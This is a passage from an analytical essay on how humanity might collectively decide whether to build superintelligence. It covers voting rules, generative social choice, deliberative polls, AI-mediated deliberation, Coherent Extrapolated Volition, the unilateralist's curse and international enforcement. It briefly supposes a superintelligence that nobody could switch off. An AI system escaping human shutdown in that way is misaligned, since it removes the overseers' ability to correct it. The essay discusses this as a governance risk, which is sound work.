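The Borda count also makes the result depend on near-copies of answers. Suppose three people prefer answer A to answer B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. If developers add a clumsier paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below B, then B wins by 7 points to 6. In Sweden's nuclear referendum, two similar options split their supporters' votes, but under the Borda count a weaker copy can help the original. An AI can easily generate dozens of paraphrases of one answer, so this is a practical problem for developers.

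*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to human feedback and concludes that no single voting rule can be used to train a model while respecting democratic norms. It also uses Sen's liberal paradox to conclude that a democratic method cannot let more than one person build her private ethical preferences into the model regardless of what others want.

Collective training can still be useful despite these conclusions. Conitzer and colleagues say the general lesson of Arrow's theorem is that voting rules must relax its independence condition, and many reasonable rules do. The conflict between people's private ethics arises because those people share a model, so developers can reduce it by giving them different models. OpenAI says no single set of behaviours is ever likely to suit everyone, and it lets users personalise its models.

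### Several statements instead of one

Other researchers look for a small set of statements that represents a whole population, including its disagreements. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write new statements and predict how much each person would agree with them. They prove that their method entitles every large enough group with a shared view to representation.

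Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, with 20 people assigned to each. Whenever 20 people would all rate some possible statement at 4 or higher, the method guarantees that at least one of them is assigned a statement she rates at 4 or higher. The guarantee covers a larger share of bigger groups. If 40 people would all rate the same statement at 4 or higher, at least 21 of them must be assigned a statement they rate that highly, because otherwise at least 20 would be left without one, which would break the guarantee.

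The method first looks for a statement and a group of 20 people whose lowest rating of that statement is as high as possible. It assigns the statement to them, sets them aside and repeats the search among everyone else. To see why the guarantee holds, consider any 20 people who would all rate some statement 4 or higher. When the first of them was assigned a statement, all 20 were still available, so the method could have chosen the statement they all rated highly. The statement it did choose must therefore have been rated 4 or higher by everyone assigned to it, including her.

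Fish and colleagues drew five statements on abortion policy from the written opinions of 100 Americans, then showed them to another 100. The researchers matched each statement to an equal-sized bloc of the second group. Of those 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is impressive for such a divisive subject, but the statements describe the disagreement without settling what the law should be.

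The proof assumes that the language model predicts people's opinions perfectly. In a sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia show that the guarantee weakens only gradually as the model makes mistakes. They also limit the total length of the statements and divide it in proportion to support, so a view held by nine people in ten gets nine-tenths of the space. Their system outperformed four alternatives on four collections of opinions, drawn from drug reviews and a Polis discussion of city improvements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls generative social choice the only method so far with provable guarantees of representation.

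This approach could help with drafting a ballot on superintelligence. Fish and colleagues note that the Brexit referendum offered no intermediate option, which might have had much more support. A language model could search for conditions on building superintelligence that both hopeful and fearful people would accept. But if the method produced three statements in favour of waiting, one in favour of building now and one in favour of never building, somebody would still have to choose among them.

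### From how to whether

A constitution can omit whatever people cannot agree on, but humanity must either build superintelligence or not. Suppose Polis sorted people into supporters and opponents of building, and 95% of supporters but only 5% of opponents agreed with the statement "build it". The statement would score less than 0.05. "Don't build it" would do equally badly, so neither would enter the constitution. The veto rules that Dong and colleagues tested on CoVal can also leave every option without approval, and in either case the default would take effect.

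Personalisation doesn't help either. It lets two people use chatbots with different values, but both must live in the same world, with or without superintelligence.

Developers can also correct a chatbot's constitution after seeing how the chatbot behaves. Anthropic's first attempts in 2023 produced models that might respond to "hey" with an apology for their earlier harmful responses. The researchers rebalanced the training data and retrained the models. Developers might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence that nobody could switch off. If the public agreed to superintelligence only on condition that it never ruled over humans, the agreement would be worth little unless developers could check in advance that the system would comply.

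The methods apply better to the details of "not yet". People could use Polis to propose and vote on the tests a system must pass, who should run them, or how to share the benefits. Those questions have many possible answers, which people could revise until someone built the system.

### The option nobody offered

No published material from these experiments includes "do not build it" as an option for participants. The 2023 instructions were to "help us pick rules for our AI chatbot". Participants could have submitted a statement against building it, but moderators would probably have removed it, because they removed statements that a constitution could not put into practice. In OpenAI's study, people could write their own criteria, but only for responses to a particular prompt.

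Some statements came fairly close to the question of whether to build superintelligence. Participants proposed that AI should never control humans or aspire to rule or lead them. One of the organisers' 21 starting statements was that AI shouldn't act in a way that might threaten humanity. All of these ideas entered the constitution as instructions for choosing responses. Another participant wanted to keep AI away from people with a criminal record. The moderators removed that statement, which would have limited who could use the technology rather than how it behaved. "AI should not give advice", which would have ruled out much of what chatbots do, was left out because too few people agreed with it.

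Because of this omission, critics can argue that consultations run by developers take for granted that superintelligence should be built. A company that asks only how its AI should behave has already decided to build it, and may later present the public's participation as consent. But someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence still has good reason to help write its rules in case somebody does, just as an opponent of a new motorway can still vote for it to have a footbridge.

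The organisers reply that AI is already here. CIP argued in 2023 that public input into generative AI's behaviour was crucial because the technology was shaping how people work and communicate, and would continue to do so. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how people use and shape AI. Huang and colleagues are more guarded, acknowledging that their method does not cover companies' governance decisions. They warn that it could do harm by distracting from those decisions or by seeming wholly suitable for making them.

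The reply is convincing for chatbots that millions of people already use, because without public consultation the companies would set all the rules. It is much weaker for superintelligence, which nobody has built. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, writes that public participation must be "fast, easy", and regrets that people associate it with slowing progress. That approach makes sense for improving a product, but a consultation on whether to build superintelligence must be able to slow progress, because otherwise the public cannot reject the project.

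A developer could also reply that governments should decide whether to build superintelligence, because one company's refusal would not bind its rivals. This is reasonable, but then helping to write a constitution cannot count as the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence demands.

Organisers could easily add "nobody should build superintelligence yet" to the next list of statements and publish the vote. But under the 2023 rule, a majority might not be enough to get it into the constitution. In the 2025 poll, 64% of Americans opposed building superhuman AI now. If the same share of participants agreed with the statement, agreement in at least one of the two groups would be 64% or lower, so the statement would miss the 0.72 cut-off for inclusion.

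## Would better-informed or idealised preferences give a different answer?

Many people polled about superintelligence have hardly thought about it before, and their answers depend on factual beliefs that could change. A voter who would accept up to a 1% risk of catastrophe and thinks the risk is 0.5% would change her vote if evidence convinced her that it was 2%, even though she would still want the same things.

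One remedy is to inform people before asking them. A more ambitious one is to work out what they would want if they knew and understood far more than anyone does now.

### Deliberative polls and assemblies

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of the public and give the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the subject in small groups, question competing experts, and then take the poll again.

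Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford ran two such polls on AI in autumn 2025. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The participants were 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. *People Shaping AI* describes the other, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They preferred agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it.

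A citizens' assembly meets for longer and writes its own recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland who met for four days in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals. They saw immense potential in AI but did not want it to make decisions for them. They called for limits on its ability to decide autonomously. Such limits would rule out a superintelligence that governed people, though perhaps not one that only did research.

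The organisers had written to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 177 were willing to attend. These volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. A weighted draw partly corrected for these differences, but not for whatever made one person in 40 willing to spend two weekends discussing AI.

None of these events asked whether anyone should build superintelligence. Project Save the World, a volunteer group, came closer in a five-week inquiry that began in October 2025. In a discussion printed in Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, the moderator asked whether regulators should intervene now so that AI could never get out of control, and one participant replied that the problem was governance rather than design. The members chose to take part, so their views don't show what the public thinks. Peace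 Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) includes a proposal for an assembly chosen by lot. Landemore and Audrey Tang have proposed a global one (Landemore 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*).

Deliberation has tended to make people more favourable to AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that participants in a forum on chatbots, which Stanford ran with Meta, viewed AI more positively afterwards, especially if they had known little about it. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises an experiment with a control group in which people who learned about concrete uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of it. But people can support useful AI tools and still refuse to risk extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, the Americans who knew most about AI were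 the most opposed to building superhuman AI now.

### The Habermas Machine

Deliberation is slow and expensive, so Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI could mediate it (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

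About five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote then selects the best drafts from the predicted rankings. The participants rank those drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes revised versions for another vote.

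In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and a promised bonus, rather than professionals. Deliberation also brought groups closer to agreement. The larger side's lead on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, equivalent to a 60–40 split becoming 64–36. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge.

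Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population, over three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. If opinion on superintelligence shifted by 15 points, as opinion on prisons did, the share of Americans who opposed building superhuman AI now could fall from 64% to 49% or rise to 79%.

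Deliberation sometimes barely changes overall opinion. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume construction of two nuclear reactors, a yes-or-no decision about a risky technology. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that among participants who chose a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after studying the materials and 59.2% after a three-day session. Opinion on superintelligence may be less settled than opinion on nuclear power, but nobody has tested it with a deliberative poll.

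The Habermas Machine has since attracted criticism. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and that they rated the quality of the AI-run discussion lower.

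In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest how the method could reach larger groups. A thousand people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. They warn that in large groups, a system that maximises endorsement might produce short, bland statements. This seems particularly likely for statements about superintelligence. Almost everyone could endorse "build it only when it is safe", including people who think a 5% risk is safe enough and people who think 0.01% is too much.

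### Who writes the briefing?

Whoever informs the participants could steer them. The partners in Stanford's forum on AI agents included Meta and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in what participants conclude. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, which is a safeguard, but a briefing can still be one-sided even if every statement in it is true. People who read about concrete uses of AI became more supportive of it, and reading about concrete failures might have made them less supportive.

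The choice of options matters too, as it did for the collective constitutions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* points out that participants in a deliberative poll debate a restricted set of options that somebody defined in advance.

Some evidence counts against crude steering by the Habermas Machine itself. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards one side were not significantly more likely to move that way. However, the virtual assembly had no briefing or expert testimony, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a biased briefing would do.

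To measure how much a briefing's author affects opinion, organisers could randomly give half of the participants a briefing by campaigners for a prohibition and the other half one by an AI company. Each side would first correct the other's factual errors. If 60% of both halves ended up opposed to building superintelligence, the choice of author would hardly matter. If 75% of one half and 40% of the other were opposed, there would be no single informed opinion to report, because the majority view would depend on who wrote the briefing.

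### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Even a perfect briefing could only give people information that someone already has. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should instead predict what humanity would want under much better conditions, and act on that. He was proposing a goal for such a system, not addressing whether to build one.

Yudkowsky illustrates what he means by "volition" with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You choose box A because you think the diamond is there, but it is in box B. You decided on box A, but in another sense you wanted box B, and he calls that want your volition.

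Extrapolation involves much more than correcting people's factual beliefs. The system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, specifies that they would know everything the AI knew, be able to consider all the arguments, and understand themselves perfectly. Yudkowsky wanted the system to track how uncertain its predictions were, how much a person's wishes contradicted one another, and how hard the result would be to explain to her present self.

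The system would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohered, and would not choose between wishes that conflicted. It would give strong, clear wishes more weight than muddled ones, rather than simply counting how many people held each wish. In Arbital's example, nearly all humans might agree that they did not want to be turned into paperclips, and the system could act on that agreement even though they disagreed about other things.

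Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need less agreement for a "no" than for a "yes". Doing a particular thing for reasons that nobody alive can follow requires much more trust in the prediction than refraining from something because we are warned we will regret it. The more narrowly an instruction would fix humanity's future, the more agreement it should need, because it would rule out more alternatives. This resembles the case for requiring a supermajority to build but not to refuse, and it faces the same objection, that refusing can do irreversible harm too.

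### A circular procedure

Humanity cannot use Coherent Extrapolated Volition to decide beforehand whether to build a superintelligence, because the method needs a superintelligence to make its predictions. Arbital recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can align a system with complicated goals, so they must have settled the main safety question before they start. If the system then concluded that humanity would have preferred not to build it, it could shut itself down, but everyone would already have run the risk.

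The answer would also come only from the attempts that succeeded. Suppose one attempt in five kills everyone. In the other four, the system asks what people would want, and their idealised selves, knowing that it worked, might unanimously approve. They could approve even if the same people would have refused, in advance, to take a 20% risk of killing everyone.

Even if somebody could consult these idealised people today, their full information would be a problem. They would know whether a given system was safe, so they would face no gamble, but living voters need to know how large a gamble to accept. A more useful question is what probability of catastrophe a person would tolerate if she had thought carefully about her values but had no better evidence than we have.

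### Finding out without a superintelligence

Humanity could do some of the thinking itself. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first secures itself against extinction and then takes as long as it needs to decide what to do with its future. This avoids the circularity, but the decision to wait would still rest on people's existing preferences. Waiting is easier to reverse than building, so it is more reasonable to choose it on poor information. But if the reflection lasted decades, many of the people who had agreed to it would die before it ended. A pause also wouldn't guarantee reflection, since American voters have ranked AI low among the issues they care about.

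Weaker AI might instead forecast what informed people would say. Jang and colleagues tested this on the South Korean reactor poll. They gave six language models the age, sex, province, occupation and party of 498 real respondents, and had the models answer as those people. The simulated respondents then read summaries of the arguments, debated in groups of six, and answered again. The real panel ended with 59.2% in favour of resuming construction, while the simulated panels ended with between 31% and 49%. All six models therefore forecast the wrong decision, although all could name the real outcome when asked directly.

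The simulated debate seems to have contributed little. Agents that never saw one another's arguments ended up with similar results. When Jang and colleagues presented an opposing argument as the agent's own previous statement, 81–93% of agents switched sides. An argument labelled as another participant's persuaded fewer agents than the same argument with no label. The real session was much richer, with expert presentations and moderators, which may explain part of the simulation's failure.

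AI does better at informing real people. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked to chatbots, most of them about one of 12 policy topics and the rest about travel. The policy chats lasted about ten minutes on average and tended to shift opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had. Such chats could make informed opinion much cheaper to estimate. But the match was only a correlation across 65 proposals, so relying on it for a single decision would be risky, and six of the 12 topics concerned how chatbots should behave.

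*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, since reading and writing take up participants' time. DemocracyNext warns against automating too much, because assemblies also develop the civic capacities that democracy depends on. A more immediate difficulty for superintelligence is that nobody could check the models' forecast. Researchers could see that the models were wrong about the reactors because a real panel had met, but no such panel has met on superintelligence. The companies that supplied the models might also have a stake in the forecast.

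### Would these preferences still be ours?

A person might not recognise the wishes of her idealised self as her own. Suppose a devout woman opposes superintelligence on religious grounds, but a version of her that had considered every argument would have lost her faith and supported it. She could reasonably call that version somebody else. A defender of idealised preferences can reply that we all accept some correction. A patient who asks for a drug without knowing that she is allergic to it does not really want the drug. But losing her faith would change the devout woman's values, which learning about an allergy does not do. The objection is therefore weak against informing voters, and becomes stronger the more their idealised selves differ from who they are now.

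Idealised preferences may also fail to converge. Real deliberation narrows disagreement, but usually not by much. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that gaps between people who used chatbots and people who did not generally shrank in the forum with Meta. In the deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The chatbot conversations did not reduce it. Perhaps people would converge if they had unlimited time and knowledge rather than a weekend, but two people might also reach different conclusions because they met the same arguments in a different order.

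Yudkowsky's answer is that the system should not act where people's wishes diverge. This does not help with the decision to build, because not acting would mean not building, which is one of the two options.

Even a perfect prediction that people would accept superintelligence does not mean they have accepted it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to John Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Surgeons operate on unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree, but only because they cannot ask them. They must respect a conscious patient's refusal, even if she would change her mind with more medical training. Most people can be asked about superintelligence, so their idealised preferences could not supply the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. Idealised preferences might still help to represent young children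 or people not yet born.

A forecast can still serve as advice. Someone with good evidence that voters would come to regret building superintelligence, or refusing to build it, can tell them so before the vote and leave the choice to them.

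## Who could take the decision, and would it hold?

At present, any company or government able to build superintelligence can go ahead even if everyone else refuses. The views voters would hold after a good briefing therefore hardly matter.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that such a rule goes wrong even if everyone involved cares only about the common good. Suppose that building would be a mistake, and that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is 41%. With *N* developers who each err with probability *p*, the chance is

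1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With ten developers it is 65%. The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. Nobody has to be biased or selfish, because the most optimistic person decides. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one, the grazier Thomas Austin, who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

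Vetoes create the opposite problem. If five governments can each block a good treaty, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 41% of the time. Requiring everyone's agreement to build superintelligence would therefore prevent one party from wrongly going ahead, but it would also let one party wrongly block the project.

### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that someone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to follow it.

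Developers could share their evidence and reasoning, though they might still disagree afterwards, and some evidence is dangerous to share. They could also correct their own estimates without talking to one another. A developer about to proceed alone should ask what the project is worth given that everyone else thinks it a mistake. In one version of the model, projects are as likely to be good as bad, and estimates err by about as much as the projects' true values vary. If only one developer can act, it should then proceed on any estimate above zero. With two, each should require an estimate more than 0.54 standard deviations of the error above zero, and with four, more than 1.

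The remaining remedy is for developers to defer to the group even when they still think it is wrong, for example by accepting a majority vote. If the five developers voted, they would wrongly approve building superintelligence less than 1% of the time. But that figure applies when their errors are independent, and voting would not help if all five relied on the same misleading safety test.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often manage the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials are meant to catch them. Markets also benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think are worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most when there is a small chance of disaster, the field is poorly regulated or the technology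 is new, and he says all three apply to future AI.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that history does not support conformity, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding this. Many advances did begin with someone who ignored the majority. However, history is a poor guide to gambles with extinction. Australians could learn from the introduction of rabbits because they survived it, but nobody would be left to record a gamble that ended in extinction.

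### Bodies that could decide

Several bodies could replace the rule that one "yes" is enough.

| Body | Whose preferences it counts | Could it stop an unwilling developer? |
|---|---|---|
| National legislature | One country's voters, through their representatives | Only within its own territory |
| Treaty | The governments that sign | Only if the signatories enforce it |
| UN General Assembly | All member governments, one vote each | No, it can only recommend |
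| UN Security Council | Fifteen governments, five of them with a veto | Legally yes, if no veto-holder objects |
| Global referendum | Every adult who votes | Only if governments carry out the result |
| Global citizens' assembly | A random sample of humanity | Only if governments carry out the result |

The bodies that represent the most people have the least power. A national legislature can send police to a data centre, but it doesn't represent most of the people at risk. A global referendum would include nearly all adults, but nobody has the authority to hold one.

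Counting by country can also reverse the result of counting by person. Suppose five countries vote on whether to build:

| Country | Voters (millions) | For building | Against building | Country's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12 | 48 | Against |
| B | 10 | 6 | 4 | For |
| C | 10 | 6 | 4 | For |
| D | 10 | 6 | 4 | For |
| E | 10 | 6 | 4 | For |
| Total | 100 | 36 | 64 | For, by 4 to 1 |

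The countries choose to build although 64% of the people oppose it. Real countries differ more in population than these do. China and India have over a third of the world's people but only two of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. The least populous members could form a two-thirds majority there while representing less than a tenth of the world's people.

The argument for counting by country is that small nations would otherwise have almost no influence over a decision that could end them too. One compromise is to require a majority of both people and countries, as Switzerland does with voters and cantons when it amends its constitution. In the example, a motion to build would then fail, but so would a motion to prohibit building, because four of the five countries would reject it, and the default would apply.

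### The politics of 2026

American voters would have a say on the Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence, through Congress and the president. The bill would direct the federal government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide, but the citizens of those countries would have no vote on it. When Sanders announced the bill on 3 September, Axios said it was unclear how much support it had. The bill would need the usual three-fifths of senators to end debate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

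President Trump is unlikely to sign. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*). He also said that US documents would use that term for AI in general, which could make a law against superintelligence harder to word. CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reports that he dismissed international control as a "globalist scheme". His opposition is enough to rule out a binding decision in the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

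A week later, Trump announced an accord with AI companies that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and the leaders of six companies signed it (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). It reflects the preferences of one administration and six executives. Voters elected Trump, but most of them seem to disagree with him on this subject. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

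China has presented itself as a supporter of international governance. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, where China and 28 other countries started a joint initiative. The initiative has the support of 29 governments, but not necessarily of their citizens, and supporting shared governance does not commit China to a halt.

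The UN held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* traces the event to a General Assembly resolution. Such a dialogue lets small states voice their views, but governments that want binding rules would still have to negotiate a treaty. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) sets out an ambitious plan that includes a global framework for evaluating the most advanced AI, but even that plan would preserve national sovereignty.

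Some of the pressure to slow down comes from inside the AI companies. In July over 1,000 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a chosen level of capability are developed within a jurisdiction. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and promised independent evaluators lasting access to the company's systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. Unless a government turns such promises into law, they reflect only the preferences of the people who run the companies.

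The consumer group Public Citizen and others have taken the dispute to court. A judge would apply existing law without directly counting anyone's preferences, though elected legislators wrote much of that law.

### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma?

Many people in the industry want to slow down, but they don't. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, blame two linked races. Companies fear their rivals, and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. The companies' main argument against binding rules at home is therefore that "if we slow down, China wins."

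Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a stag hunt, and they deny that either is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters who stay together catch a stag, which they all prefer, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the others go hungry. A hunter therefore leaves only if she doubts that the others will stay.

Whether they are right depends on what a country could gain by racing alone. Suppose two countries can each pace themselves or race. Pacing together is worth 4 to each. Winning a race is worth 10, losing is worth 0, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. But any race has some chance of ending in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to everyone. If that chance is 70%, the payoffs are as follows, with country A's first:

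| Stag hunt | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Each country prefers to pace if the other does and to race if the other does. It should pace if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same, so trust can solve the problem. If the chance of catastrophe is only 50%, the game changes:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
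|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Now each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer pacing together to racing each other. Trust makes no difference, because a country would race even if it were certain that its rival would pace.

With these payoffs, the game is a stag hunt only if both countries put the chance of catastrophe above 60%. If winning were worth 5 instead of 10, the threshold would be 20%. A government that accepted the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% would be in a stag hunt only if it valued winning alone at less than about 4.2, barely more than pacing together. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he values it much more than that. One such government is enough to prevent cooperation, because the best reply to a country that always races is to race.

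Landemore and Tang's remedy may be sounder than their diagnosis. They want an assurance mechanism that lets each side see that the others are keeping to the agreed pace. If inspectors immediately caught a country racing and its rival responded by racing too, the first country would get about 2.5 rather than 5, which is less than the 4 it would get if both kept to the agreed pace. Quick detection can therefore sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma, unless a short secret lead is enough to win.

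### A citizens' assembly for humanity

Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who could do some of the verification. But the companies would engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government would have little reason to trust the verdict. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

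Randomly chosen citizens could not inspect a training run themselves, so they would depend on technical experts. The citizens could more plausibly set the thresholds, choose the evaluators and judge whether the evidence met the agreed standard. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* similarly suggests that assemblies could set limits on officials before an emergency and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

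Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already made the case for choosing citizens by lot. A month before the essay with Tang, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, set out a process with three stages:

- AI companies use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models turn the answers into a draft constitution within months, recording where regions disagree.
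- People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
- Local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global assembly, which can ratify, amend or replace the draft. The UN would convene it.

This order would produce something usable if time ran out. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so the first stage could reach more people than any government can. However, it would miss people without internet access, and companies that want to build superintelligence would run it. Landemore acknowledges that the result would have limited legitimacy and that AI models tend to compress the world's moral diversity. The later stages are meant to correct both problems. The proposed questions are more about what AI is for than whether anyone should build superintelligence, so the organisers would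 have to add that question.

Landemore expects the finished constitution to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. She admits that signatories violate the Declaration daily. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to supplies of chips. A norm that gains force over decades could do a lot for the long-term governance of AI, but it might come too late to stop the first superintelligence.

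A global assembly has met before, on climate change. In late 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly drew 100 locations by a lottery weighted by population, recruited candidates near each one through local organisations, and then selected 100 members to resemble humanity. The members deliberated online for several weeks and presented a declaration at the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow.

The experiment showed that ordinary people from very different countries can deliberate together, given interpreters, equipment and local help. It also showed that such an assembly can do little without a mandate, since the governments negotiating in Glasgow had no duty to answer it. Legislatures could partly fix this by committing in advance to respond publicly to each recommendation. The Global Citizens' Assembly supports Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international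 AI governance.

The assembly's size is another limitation. With 100 members, each member represents about 80 million people, and most countries have no member. Chance alone could move the result by about ten percentage points in either direction, so a vote of 55 to 45 would not show what most of humanity would decide. With 1,000 members, the margin of error would fall to about three points.

### The case against a global vote

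Enforcing a vote to wait would mean restraining every capable developer for as long as the wait lasted, whereas a vote to build would need no enforcement because willing developers already exist. If three governments each had an independent 5% chance per year of breaking a ban, the chance of all three complying for ten years would be about 21%.

Supporters of a global decision can reply that penalties and inspections could lower this 5%. At 1%, the chance of ten years' compliance would rise to 74%. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests making access to markets depend on compliance with global standards. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Once it set an end date for harmful refrigerants, investors pressed companies to switch. But those companies had substitutes, and secretly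 making the old refrigerants could not have given anyone control of the world.

Secrecy is a more serious problem for superintelligence. Large data centres are hard to hide, so Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would limit computing power. If better algorithms let developers train dangerous systems on less hardware, inspectors would have to watch many more sites. They would only have to catch violations that could succeed before other countries responded, but nobody knows how long that would take.

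An enforcer strong enough to stop everyone else might use its position to build superintelligence for itself. *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* argues that people will keep their civil liberties after superintelligence only if those who control it allow them. That is a reason to fear both a powerful enforcer and the winner of an unrestricted race. Governments could reduce the danger by having one body inspect, another rule on violations, and many countries impose the penalties. But this division would also give more governments a chance to delay or block a response.

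Even before enforcement begins, autocratic governments can falsify the count. Suppose such governments control 40% of the world's votes and report that 99% of their citizens favour building. The proposal would then pass with the support of only about 17% of everyone else. Excluding those citizens would be no fairer, since they would face the same risk as everyone else and did not choose the governments that misreport their wishes.

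A citizens' assembly is partly protected from government interference, because independent recruiters need to reach only a few people in each country and members can vote in secret. A government could still deny the recruiters entry or threaten members' families. In a referendum, organisers could publish the result with and without the doubtful votes. If 40% of votes were doubtful, falsification could not change the outcome as long as more than about 83% of the other voters chose the same option, because they would then be a majority of all voters.
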